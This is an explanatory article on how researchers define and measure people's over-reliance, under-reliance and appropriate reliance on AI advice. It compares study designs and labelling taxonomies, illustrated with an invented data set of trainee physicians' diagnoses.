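# Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance on AI advice: definitions, taxonomies and measurement

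## What reliance on AI advice is and why researchers measure it

Reliance on AI advice is the behaviour of following a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system when making a decision. The person makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. Physicians, loan officers and judges already work this way with some systems. These systems are often right but also make mistakes, so ignoring them and accepting everything they produce are both harmful. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and management therefore study how well people distinguish good advice from bad.

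A physician reads a breast scan and concludes that it shows cancer (the *initial judgement*). A diagnostic system then classifies the same scan as clear (the *advice*). The physician looks again, accepts the advice and records "no cancer" (the *final decision*). A later biopsy finds a tumour. The biopsy result serves as *ground truth*, the answer researchers treat as correct when judging the advice and the decisions. Without the system, the physician would have caught the cancer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use a similar case in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* to show what goes wrong when people routinely accept AI advice.

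The opposite failure is rejecting correct advice. A second physician sees nothing on a scan and overrules the system when it flags a tumour, but a biopsy shows that the system was right.

### Reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude

The research literature distinguishes reliance from trust, though in everyday speech they mean much the same thing. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that follows. This distinction draws on a model by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence all affect whether intentions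 become behaviour, and defining trust to include behaviour would hide their influence.

Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who distrusts COMPAS, a program used in American courts to score defendants' risk of reoffending, after a bad experience with it. The judge may still base a sentence on the score because there is no alternative or because the score takes some of the responsibility away. People can also trust a system or adviser without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, and Schemmer and colleagues mention a person who trusts an adviser in general but decides that one piece of advice is mistaken. What people say about machines can also contradict what they do. Lee and See report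 a finding by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) that people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but rejected the automated aids more readily.

Lee and See call it overtrust when a person expects more than the system can deliver and distrust when the person expects less. Overtrust makes inappropriate reliance more likely, but researchers cannot infer one from the other, so a trust questionnaire is no substitute for a record of decisions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Twenty of them also collected subjective ratings, such as confidence or trust, but the reviewers conclude that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people relied on the system appropriately. Eckhardt and colleagues note that some philosophers doubt anyone can trust an inanimate object at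 all, a dispute that researchers need not settle if they measure decisions.

### The basic terms

Most researchers judge reliance case by case, by whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. *Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, as the first physician did. *Under-reliance* means rejecting right advice, as the second did. *Appropriate reliance* means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. The last term can be confusing because, in ordinary English, a person who rejects advice has not relied on it.

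These definitions leave out motive and skill. A physician who tossed a coin to decide whether to follow the system would count as relying appropriately in about half of all cases. The definitions also leave out the physician's initial judgement, which some stricter schemes take into account.

Some researchers define over-reliance a little more broadly. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, include both adopting a wrong output and delegating a task that the person should have kept. One of their examples is a programmer who accepts generated code with security holes despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Another is the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all generated by a language model.

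### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary is older than present-day AI and comes from research on automation, for example in cockpits and factories. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. *Use* is when an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who have to work with the result, which can cause both misuse and disuse.

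Disuse often results from false alarms. Suppose a danger is present in one check out of 1,000 and an alarm goes off by mistake in 5% of the safe ones. Operators then hear about fifty false alarms for every real one, and may stop responding. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

Lee and See adopted the terms misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse was the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse was some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and the subtitle of their review made appropriate reliance the goal. But as Schemmer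 and colleagues point out, Lee and See never defined appropriate reliance explicitly. They gave misuse and disuse as examples of inappropriate reliance. They also remarked that it may be appropriate to rely on imperfect automation even though some outcomes will then be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that counts each of those outcomes as over-reliance.

Unlike an autopilot, which flies the plane until somebody intervenes, a risk score has no effect until somebody acts on it. To study this kind of advice, AI researchers borrowed the *judge-advisor system*, a framework from a separate line of research on advice between people. The usual reference is *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The "judge" (not a legal term here) is whoever has to make the decision and answer for it, and the "advisor" is the source of the advice.

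*Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviewed the early studies, and *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 later ones. In the typical laboratory experiment, participants answer a numerical question, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers, and then give a revised estimate. Researchers often compare that estimate with a benchmark, such as the equally weighted average of the participant's own opinion and the advice.

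The procedure changes little when the advisor is a machine. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence, then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation and predicted again. Recording the initial judgement lets researchers see what changed after the advice.

Research on AI advice also inherited the limits of laboratory experiments, which about 82% of the articles reviewed by Kämmer and colleagues used. Participants in these experiments usually decide within minutes, cannot choose whether to receive advice, and have no past or future relationship with the advisor. Their situation is rather different from that of a physician who has worked with the same diagnostic system for three years.

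### From more acceptance to better selection

For a long time, research on AI advice was mostly about getting people to take more of it. Schemmer and colleagues observe that studies of acceptance, utilisation, compliance or trust all shared, with some nuances, the goal of maximising how much AI advice people follow. Around 2020, several research groups began to argue for selective reliance instead.

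Part of the argument is that older work often assumed perfect advice, which is reasonable for arithmetic but much less so for diagnosis. The interests behind the advice have also changed. A financial adviser who earns a bonus on certain products wants the client to accept the recommendation whether or not it is good. Many AI systems now exist to help the person deciding, and their designers gain nothing when that person accepts a mistake.

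Researchers also measure reliance because it affects how well a person and a system perform together. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 80% of the time will be right 80% of the time, whatever they know. *Complementary performance*, where the two together do better than either does alone, requires the person to overrule the system in more cases where it is wrong than where it is right.

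The accuracy of final decisions does not show what went wrong when people used AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes two mechanisms behind disappointing results: people may take too little of the advice, or they may be unable to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. These problems need different remedies. Encouraging people to take more advice helps when the AI system is more accurate than they are, but can make their decisions worse when it is less accurate. Researchers therefore need to examine which advice people followed and which they rejected before choosing a remedy.

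Reports of accidents are a poor substitute for such data. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that incidents involving over-reliance increased as AI spread. They counted any reliance without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation as over-reliance, which is broader than following wrong advice. Such a database probably also misses most under-reliance, since few people report that someone ignored a correct warning.

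### Tendencies and long-term dependence

Two other terms often appear alongside over- and under-reliance. *Automation bias* is a tendency to rely too much on automated systems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether, sometimes because they have seen it fail. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the term to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015).

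Both terms name possible explanations of behaviour, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance, in the case-by-case sense, are events that a researcher can count. The first physician may have dropped a correct diagnosis out of a habit of deferring to machines, because the system's reading seemed more convincing after a second look at the scan, or to save time at the end of a long shift. The data would look the same in all three cases. If the system's errors are impossible to spot, even a careful and unbiased person will follow many of them.

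Counts of single decisions also do not show how reliance affects people over the years. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" for failures of judgement in particular instances and "overdependence" for a pattern in which a person substitutes the system for their own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A radiologist who accepts correct advice every day for ten years has never over-relied, but may no longer be able to read a scan unaided. A newcomer who accepts one wrong answer on the first day has over-relied without yet becoming overdependent.

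The two can also reinforce each other, because a person who has lost the skill to do a task is less able to notice when the advice is wrong. How much the loss matters depends on the tool. Slower mental arithmetic matters little if the calculator is practically never wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues worry more about language models, which people use for writing, reasoning and personal judgement, and which are not reliably correct in any of them. Nearly all current measures assess single decisions, so a good score on them is not evidence that people are keeping their skills.

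### Why the definitions matter

Even for single decisions, the definition can determine whether a person is judged to rely on AI too much or too little. Suppose a physician makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses with a system that is right in 99 of them. The physician follows the system in 97 cases, including the one where it is wrong, and overrules it in three cases where it is right. On the case-by-case definition, the physician appears to over-rely as much as possible, having accepted all the wrong advice. But the physician got 96 diagnoses right and would have got 99 right by always following the system, so, judged by results, the physician relied on it too little.

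## Designing a study in which reliance can be seen

The physician who followed the system in 97 cases out of 100 might have reached most of those diagnoses alone. Researchers can't tell from the final decisions, because these leave out what the physician thought before seeing the advice. They have to plan how to find this out before they collect any data.

### One step or two

In a *one-step design*, the advice appears together with the question and the person answers once. In a *two-step design*, the person answers first, then sees the advice and may revise.

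One-step data are enough to calculate the *agreement percentage*, the share of final decisions that match the advice, and to count cases of over-reliance and under-reliance. A two-step design also records the person's answer before they see the advice. Researchers can then set aside *confirmation cases*, in which the person and the system agreed from the start, and concentrate on *disagreement cases*, in which they differed. They can also compute the *switch percentage*, the share of cases in which the person changed to the system's answer, as well as *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR). RAIR is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where they were first wrong and the advice was right. RSR is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where they were first right and the advice was wrong.

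Studies are divided between one-step and two-step designs. Eckhardt and colleagues counted 36 articles with a two-step design and 35 with a one-step design. Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann (2024) found a similar split among the 55 experiments they classified in *For Those About to Rely*. However, of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step or longer sequence and only four used a one-step design (some used both), partly because several of the measures Raees and Papangelis looked for need an initial judgement.

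Requiring participants to answer before they see the advice makes the experiment less like the workplace, because most real systems simply display their advice. People may also be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given, and reopening a finished decision takes effort.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI system's output alongside the image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The one-step group agreed with the system on 91% of findings and the two-step group on 89%. The gap is small because the great majority of findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the system flagged a finding as present, the one-step group marked it 71% of the time and the two-step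 group 65%.

The two-step radiologists rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they had first disagreed with the system, although the system was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%). They rated the advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the one-step group. Despite the extra step, both groups spent about the same time per image, a little over three minutes on average.

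Lower agreement with the system did not mean better judgement. On the findings with the most reliable ground truth, the one-step group was slightly more accurate when the system was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few radiologists, the second gap could easily be due to chance, but the pattern suggests that seeing the advice first increases reliance on both good and bad advice.

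Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran a similar comparison with 150 laypeople in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave assessments that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it.

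The 66.2% describes people who had not yet received any advice. Once they had seen the wrong assessment and could confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same stage, and the difference was not statistically significant. Answering first therefore did not protect people much. Only 25 of the 150 adopted the system's answer outright. Most of those who went wrong chose "medium" instead, so a count of people who followed the wrong advice would miss them.

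Agudo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as evidence that answering before seeing the AI's advice reduces over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. When a simulated AI system pointed to the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if its advice appeared at once and 48% of the time if they first faced one of three hurdles: answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button to see the advice. The results for the three hurdles did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports hurdles in general more than it supports two-step designs. The hurdles did not improve accuracy across all questions, which was 57% with them and 56% without.

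These experiments suggest that people follow advice less when they have to answer first. A switching rate from a two-step study may therefore understate how much the same advice would influence people in a workplace where it is on the screen from the start.

Researchers who want to keep the one-step format can give the same cases to a second group that gets no advice, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) does. On questions where the AI model had low confidence, one form of assistance that showed people the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers interpret this asymmetry as over-reliance. But some people may have dropped right answers while others corrected wrong ones, and a group average can hide this.

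*Beyond AI advice* combines both approaches across ten datasets. Where people had recorded initial judgements, the researchers could observe how often people adopted advice that contradicted those judgements. For the other datasets, they inferred this rate from the answers of people who had worked without AI, which assumes that both groups would have answered alike without advice. They estimate that when advice contradicted people's own judgement, people adopted it only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

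Fogliato and colleagues found another way to detect influence without an initial judgement. Their system flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%, so findings just below and just above that threshold were nearly alike except for the flag. In the one-step group, radiologists marked 20% of findings just below the threshold as present, and 48% of those just above it. In the two-step group, they marked 25% and 40%.

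| Design | Scores it allows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | Agreement percentage; over-reliance and under-reliance by case | Whether the advice changed a particular answer |
| One-step with an unaided group | The same, plus the average effect of advice on accuracy | Which people switched, and in which direction |
| Two-step | All the one-step scores, plus switch percentage, RAIR and RSR | How people decide when the advice is there from the start |

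### Real, simulated and planted advice

To measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, researchers need to give participants some right advice and some wrong advice. Eckhardt and colleagues found studies in which the advice was always right, so nobody could over-rely on it. Of the 71 articles in their survey, 29 used no working AI system. In those 29, the researchers made up the advice and told participants that it came from an AI, which is known as the *Wizard of Oz* method. Another 19 articles used a real model but showed only outputs that the researchers had selected, and 21 let people work with a live system. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven used simulated AI and 15 used actual AI.

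Simulating the AI lets researchers control its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues made their system overlook the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and recommend a replacement for the second highest. Anyone who looked carefully at the picture had a chance of noticing the error. Agudo and colleagues planted errors by reversing the verdict that the witness statements supported. Researchers who study chatbots also plant errors so that they know where the errors are.

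Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, randomized the program's mistakes. For each question, the program drew a confidence level between 50% and 95%, showed it to the participant, and gave the right answer with that probability. Advice shown with 80% confidence was therefore right 80% of the time, which is seldom true of real models. In another version, the program displayed more confidence than its accuracy justified.

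Real models often make errors on cases that people also find hard. In the data from *Beyond AI advice*, when one person disagreed with the AI system and the system was wrong, a second person who had not seen the advice agreed with the system 53% of the time. Errors drawn at random can fall on any question and are probably easier to catch, so a study that uses them may find less over-reliance than a real model would cause.

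By planting errors, researchers can make sure that every participant sees enough wrong advice for an individual over-reliance score, whereas some participants using a live system may see hardly any. But researchers can estimate how often people would over-rely on a system in practice only by testing the live system on a representative sample of cases.

### How often the advice is wrong

Good systems make too few mistakes for a short experiment. If a system is right 95% of the time, a participant who sees 40 cases will see about two mistakes. RSR counts only the mistakes on cases the participant first answered correctly. That may leave one case, and a score based on one case can only be 0 or 1. If the researchers make half the advice wrong, the same participant will see 20 mistakes, and ten of them may be usable.

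Many researchers deliberately show participants more mistakes than the system would normally make. Eckhardt and colleagues distinguish *model accuracy*, how often the system is right in general, from *sampling accuracy*, how often it is right in the cases participants see. In one study from their survey, participants saw eight cases with five right answers, a sampling accuracy of 62.5%, although model accuracy was higher.

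The mix of right and wrong advice can reverse a study's conclusion even if people behave in exactly the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) fixed the AI system's accuracy at 75%, and participants who overrode the advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. If half the advice had been wrong and people had overridden right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, that ratio would have been a third as large, and overriding might have corrected more errors than it introduced. Agreement percentage and overall accuracy also depend on the mix. Scores that use only right advice or only wrong advice, such as RAIR and RSR, do not have this arithmetical problem.

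However, people's behavior depends on how often the advice is wrong. Someone who sees a mistake in every second case will learn to distrust the system. That distrust is justified within the experiment, but not in deployment if the deployed system is wrong only once in twenty cases. RAIR and RSR are also affected, because both depend on how cautious the participant is.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2025 experiment on how *class imbalance* affects reliance and interacts with *base-rate neglect*. Class imbalance arises when some outcomes are much rarer than others in a model's training data. Base-rate neglect is the human tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The experiment shows what a study can reveal, and what it can distort, by giving equal amounts of right and wrong advice.

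Von Felten and colleagues trained two models to tell the common cold, influenza and dengue fever apart from lists of symptoms, one using equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other using mostly dengue cases. Forty-six laypeople in the United Kingdom then diagnosed 60 fictitious patients with each model in a two-step design. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease and dengue as very rare. On test data, the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced one 73%. But the researchers followed a procedure of Schemmer and colleagues and selected 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so participants saw both models be right exactly half the time.

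With the balanced model, average RAIR was 0.55 and RSR was 0.58. With the unbalanced model, RAIR fell to 0.12 while RSR rose to 0.75. People who used the unbalanced model mostly kept their own answers, so they avoided more of the wrong advice but also rejected most of the right advice that could have helped them. Both models were wrong equally often, so the number of mistakes cannot explain the difference. Von Felten and colleagues attribute it to the pattern of mistakes, and suggest that some participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the model altogether.

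The scores are weak evidence of how people would use either model in practice, because participants saw mistakes almost three times as often as the balanced model made them on test data, and almost twice as often as the unbalanced model did. The RAIR of 0.12, which would normally suggest severe under-reliance, may partly be a sensible response to a tool that was wrong half the time and too often suggested a very rare disease. The cases also did not match the instructions, because the researchers had generated as many dengue patients as patients with colds. A participant who took the rarity of dengue seriously could therefore lose marks.

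The unbalanced model also affected the answers people gave before seeing its advice. As the trials went on, participants became more likely to choose dengue in their initial judgements. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so it is exploratory. In a two-step design, earlier advice may therefore shape an initial judgement even though the person has not yet seen advice on that case. RAIR and RSR sort cases by the initial judgement, so this drift changes which cases they include. Some researchers measure people's skill in a separate round before introducing the AI system, which at least gives a starting point that its advice has not affected.

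### What participants know and what they earn

People can hardly rely on a system sensibly if they do not know how accurate it is. Agudo and colleagues nevertheless did not tell participants that their system was right in two cases out of three, because officials who use such systems usually do not have this information. This makes the experiment more realistic but the result harder to interpret. Participants who reject correct advice may have judged the case badly or assumed that the system was less accurate than it was. Stating the accuracy removes some of this doubt, as long as the figure matches the cases that participants see. Telling participants that a system is 82% accurate misleads them if it then fails half the time.

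Participants can also learn from feedback after each case, but Schaschek and colleagues found that 40 of the 55 experiments gave none. Without feedback, people can judge the system only by comparing its answers with their own, so they may never discover when both are wrong.

Srinivasan and Thomason told participants the right answer after each of 30 problems and asked how much they now trusted the system. When doctors reported high trust, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses on the next problem, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When they reported low trust, they rejected 68% of the right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Feedback therefore lets researchers follow reliance as it changes, but those changes make a single average score less informative, because it mixes early decisions with later, better-informed ones. The order of mistakes also matters. In a second experiment,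 Agudo and colleagues made sure the first piece of advice was correct so that people would gain some confidence in the system.

Payment affects how hard people try. According to Schaschek and colleagues, 24 of the 55 experiments paid people for performance and 16 offered no reward at all. Payment schemes also differ widely. Buçinca and colleagues gave a $3 bonus to the best performer in each batch of participants, while Srinivasan and Thomason paid $0.10 for every correct final decision. Von Felten and colleagues promised up to £0.50 for accuracy and then paid everyone the full amount.

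In a two-step design, paying only for the final decision gives participants no financial reason to think about their first answer. Someone who guesses and then accepts the advice will sometimes replace a wrong answer with a right one. RAIR counts this as a success, even though the participant used no judgement. Paying for both answers would give participants a reason to take the first one seriously.

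### Who takes part

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies. Twenty used novices, and half of the 22 acknowledged the limits of recruiting laypeople or of setting tasks outside their expertise. Eckhardt and colleagues found that 47 of 71 articles recruited people through online marketplaces for paid tasks, and only nine used domain experts.

Expertise affects which scores researchers can compute. Suppose a two-step study contains 20 cases with right advice and 20 with wrong advice. A novice who is right half the time supplies about ten cases for RAIR and ten for RSR. An expert who is right 90% of the time supplies 18 for RSR but only two for RAIR, which is too few for a useful individual score. Researchers can choose harder cases to correct this, as Fogliato and colleagues did by favouring X-rays on which other radiologists had disagreed. But such cases have a less certain ground truth and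 are less typical of everyday work.

Results from novices may not carry over to experts. Agudo and colleagues justified using laypeople by citing earlier research in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike when using risk scores. The radiologists who revised almost nothing give some reason to doubt that similarity, since experts may have settled routines and more confidence in their first answer. Experts may also behave differently at work than in a study. Fogliato and colleagues point out that their participants saw a single image without the animal's history and knew that no animal's treatment depended on the answer.

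Experts are also hard to recruit and sometimes hard to verify. Srinivasan and Thomason found their doctors through an online marketplace and excluded anyone whose initial answers were close to random guessing, because such people might have lied about their qualifications. This precaution is reasonable, but it could also exclude real doctors who did badly, including some of the people most likely to need the advice. Studies with experts also tend to be small. Raees and Papangelis report an average of about 309 participants per study, whereas Fogliato and colleagues had 19 and estimated beforehand that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement.

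## Labelling each decision: the main taxonomies

A two-step study produces three answers for every case: the initial judgement, the advice and the final decision. Each can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations. Researchers disagree about what to call them. A decision that one paper calls over-reliance may have a different name in another, or may not be counted at all.

An invented data set shows how much this matters. In a two-step study, trainee physicians read 200 scans and decide whether each one shows a tumour. The ground truth is certain. Before seeing advice, the trainees are right in 120 cases (60%), while the system is right in 150 (75%). After seeing its advice, the trainees are right in 144 (72%). Their initial answers match the system's in 110 cases, of which 90 are right and 20 wrong. In the other 90, the two disagree and the system is right in 60.

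Raees and Papangelis distinguish three ways of labelling such decisions. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

| Initial judgement | Advice | Final decision | Decisions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 18 | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
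| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 24 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 36 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) | Detrimental over-reliance |
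| Right | Wrong | Right | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 2 | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 88 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

### The traditional view

The traditional view uses the basic case-by-case definitions, which depend only on the advice and the final decision. Under this view, the data set has 30 cases of over-reliance, 26 of under-reliance and 144 of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often use these labels without defining them.

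The best reason to label decisions this way is that the outcome is what matters to patients. Someone with an undetected tumour is no better off because the trainee would have missed it without the advice. A hospital that wants to know how many of the system's mistakes its staff fail to catch needs the full count of 30. Researchers can also apply the labels to records of ordinary work, where nobody recorded their own judgement before seeing the advice.

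These labels do not show whether the advice changed the trainee's decision. In 18 of the 30 decisions that count as over-reliance, the trainee had already made the same mistake as the system. The trainee gave up a right answer in only the other 12. Schemmer and colleagues argue that there is a major ethical difference between convincing somebody to accept a mistake and giving wrong advice to somebody who could not have solved the case alone. The same problem affects successes, since trainees followed right advice 124 times but had already reached the right answer in 88 of those cases.

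The system may have done harm in the 18 repeated errors. A trainee who was unsure about a scan might have looked again or asked a colleague if the system had not agreed with them. The three answers don't show whether this happened. To find out, researchers would need a second group of trainees to reconsider the same scans without advice, and then compare how many errors each group corrects.

### The appropriateness view

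Schemmer and colleagues label only cases where the person's own answer differs from the system's. Switching to the system's answer is *AI reliance*, and keeping one's own is *self-reliance*. Each is correct or incorrect depending on whether the final decision is correct. Incorrect AI reliance is over-reliance, and incorrect self-reliance is under-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the confirmation cases. When the initial judgement, the advice and the final decision are all the same, nobody can tell objectively whether the person relied on the system or on themselves. When the person initially agrees with the system but then chooses something else, it is doubtful whether "reliance" is the right word. If both were wrong and the person ends up right, they treat this as human-AI collaboration, which affects joint performance but lies outside their scheme.

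In the data set, this leaves 90 decisions. Trainees correctly switched to the advice 36 times and wrongly kept their own answer 24 times. They correctly kept their own answer 18 times and wrongly switched 12 times. The scheme's main strength is that each decision shows whether the person preferred their own answer or the advice when the two differed.

But the scheme gives no label to the other 110 decisions, more than half of the data. This is not unusual. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled results from six diagnostic settings with over 300 medical professionals and found that the AI's advice contradicted the professionals' first opinion in only 27% of cases. The better people and systems are at a task, the more often they will agree, and the fewer decisions will have a label. The unlabelled decisions also include errors. Of the trainees' 56 wrong final decisions,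 20 were in confirmation cases, so a hospital that used only the appropriateness view to investigate its errors would miss more than a third of them.

The labels also do not prove that the advice caused a switch. Some people change their minds because they look at the scan again. The confirmation cases give a rough idea of how often this happens, since a trainee who abandons an answer that the system has just endorsed cannot be following its advice. Trainees did this in four of 110 cases. The true rate of spontaneous changes is probably higher, because agreement gives people a reason to stop thinking. So even researchers who use the appropriateness view have some reason to report the confirmation cases, which it leaves out.

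### The dominance view

In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) started from *technological dominance*, the influence an AI system can have on human judgement. They separated a negative side of this influence, automation bias, from a positive side, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. Their approach covers all eight combinations, and they illustrated their methods with four medical case studies.

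The labels are easier to follow once the two words in each of them are separated. In a yes-or-no task, the noun describes what the person did:

- *Reliance*: the person and the system agreed, and the person kept the shared answer.
- *Under-reliance*: they agreed, but the person then chose the other answer.
- *Self-reliance*: they disagreed, and the person kept their own answer.
- *Over-reliance*: they disagreed, and the person switched to the advice.

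The adjective is "beneficial" if the final decision was right and "detrimental" if it was wrong.

The advantage is that every decision is included. The 18 repeated errors have their own label, which separates them from the 12 cases in which a trainee gave up a right answer. The two cases in which trainees abandoned a right answer that the system shared are also labelled. Researchers who study high-stakes work may want this detail, since a rare combination can still involve a serious mistake.

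Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, make a related argument against simply counting how often people agree with a system or switch to its answer. Across the four medical case studies they examined, with 330 practitioners and more than 15,000 decisions, agreement between humans and AI reached 81%, yet the AI's influence on decision quality varied considerably. In the invented data set, 77% of final decisions match the advice, but in most of these cases (106 of 154) the trainees had already chosen that answer before seeing the advice.

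The main drawback of this taxonomy is its names. A trainee who corrects a mistake by accepting correct advice is said to show "beneficial over-reliance". Most other researchers would call this appropriate, and many readers will assume that over-reliance is bad by definition. "Beneficial" can also mislead, because it does not mean that the advice helped. In 88 of the 144 decisions labelled beneficial, the trainee was already right, and in another 18 the trainee was right despite the advice.

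Members of the same research group have since used simpler terms for the errors. *Calibrating Reliance* defines *misuse* as giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and *disuse* as keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. By these definitions, the trainees had 12 cases of misuse and 24 of disuse, the same as the counts of over-reliance and under-reliance on the appropriateness view.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini treat confirmation cases differently. They asked the medical professionals to rate their confidence on a six-point scale before and after seeing the advice. When the professional's first answer, the system's advice and the final decision were all right, they counted the case as appropriate reliance only if confidence rose. When all three were wrong, they counted it only if confidence fell. The idea is that good advice should reassure people who are right, and make people who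 are wrong less sure even if they do not change their answer.

By this standard, 28% of decisions across the six settings showed appropriate reliance, ranging from 17% for heart recordings to 39% for spinal X-rays. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini suggest that values below 30% are poor and that values below 20% call for corrective measures. But a low figure does not necessarily mean that people handled the advice badly. If a physician makes a correct diagnosis and is already at the top of the six-point confidence scale, their confidence cannot rise, so the case cannot count as appropriate reliance.

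Under this rule, 56 decisions in the invented data set count whatever happens to confidence, or 28% of the total (the match with the pooled figure is a coincidence). If confidence moved in the desired direction in every other eligible case, the share would be 81%, with no change in the trainees' answers.

### One data set, different verdicts

Adding up all the labels that contain the words "over-reliance" or "under-reliance" gives very different totals for the same 200 decisions.

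| Scheme | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional view | 30 | 26 |
| Appropriateness view | 12 | 24 |
| Dominance view, beneficial and detrimental together | 48 | 4 |

On the traditional view, the trainees over-relied slightly more often than they under-relied. On the appropriateness view, they under-relied twice as often as they over-relied. On the dominance view, 36 of the 48 cases of over-reliance ended with a right answer, so its totals are not counts of errors.

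Even the first two rows do not show whether the trainees were too trusting or too sceptical. On the appropriateness view, they had 60 opportunities to under-rely and only 30 to over-rely, so a fair comparison requires rates as well as counts. As the table shows, a statement such as "over-reliance occurred 30 times" is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain which combinations they included.

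A study can use both the traditional and appropriateness views. The traditional view is suited to measuring how many of the system's errors remain in the final decisions, and the appropriateness view is better for studying how people respond when the system's advice differs from their own answer. For a two-step study, it is safest to publish all eight counts so that other researchers can work out whichever labels they prefer.

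### Adherence and overrides

Many studies do not collect an initial judgement before showing participants the AI's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, designed a scheme for these one-step studies. They call following the advice *adherence* and rejecting it *overriding*, and either can be correct or wrong.

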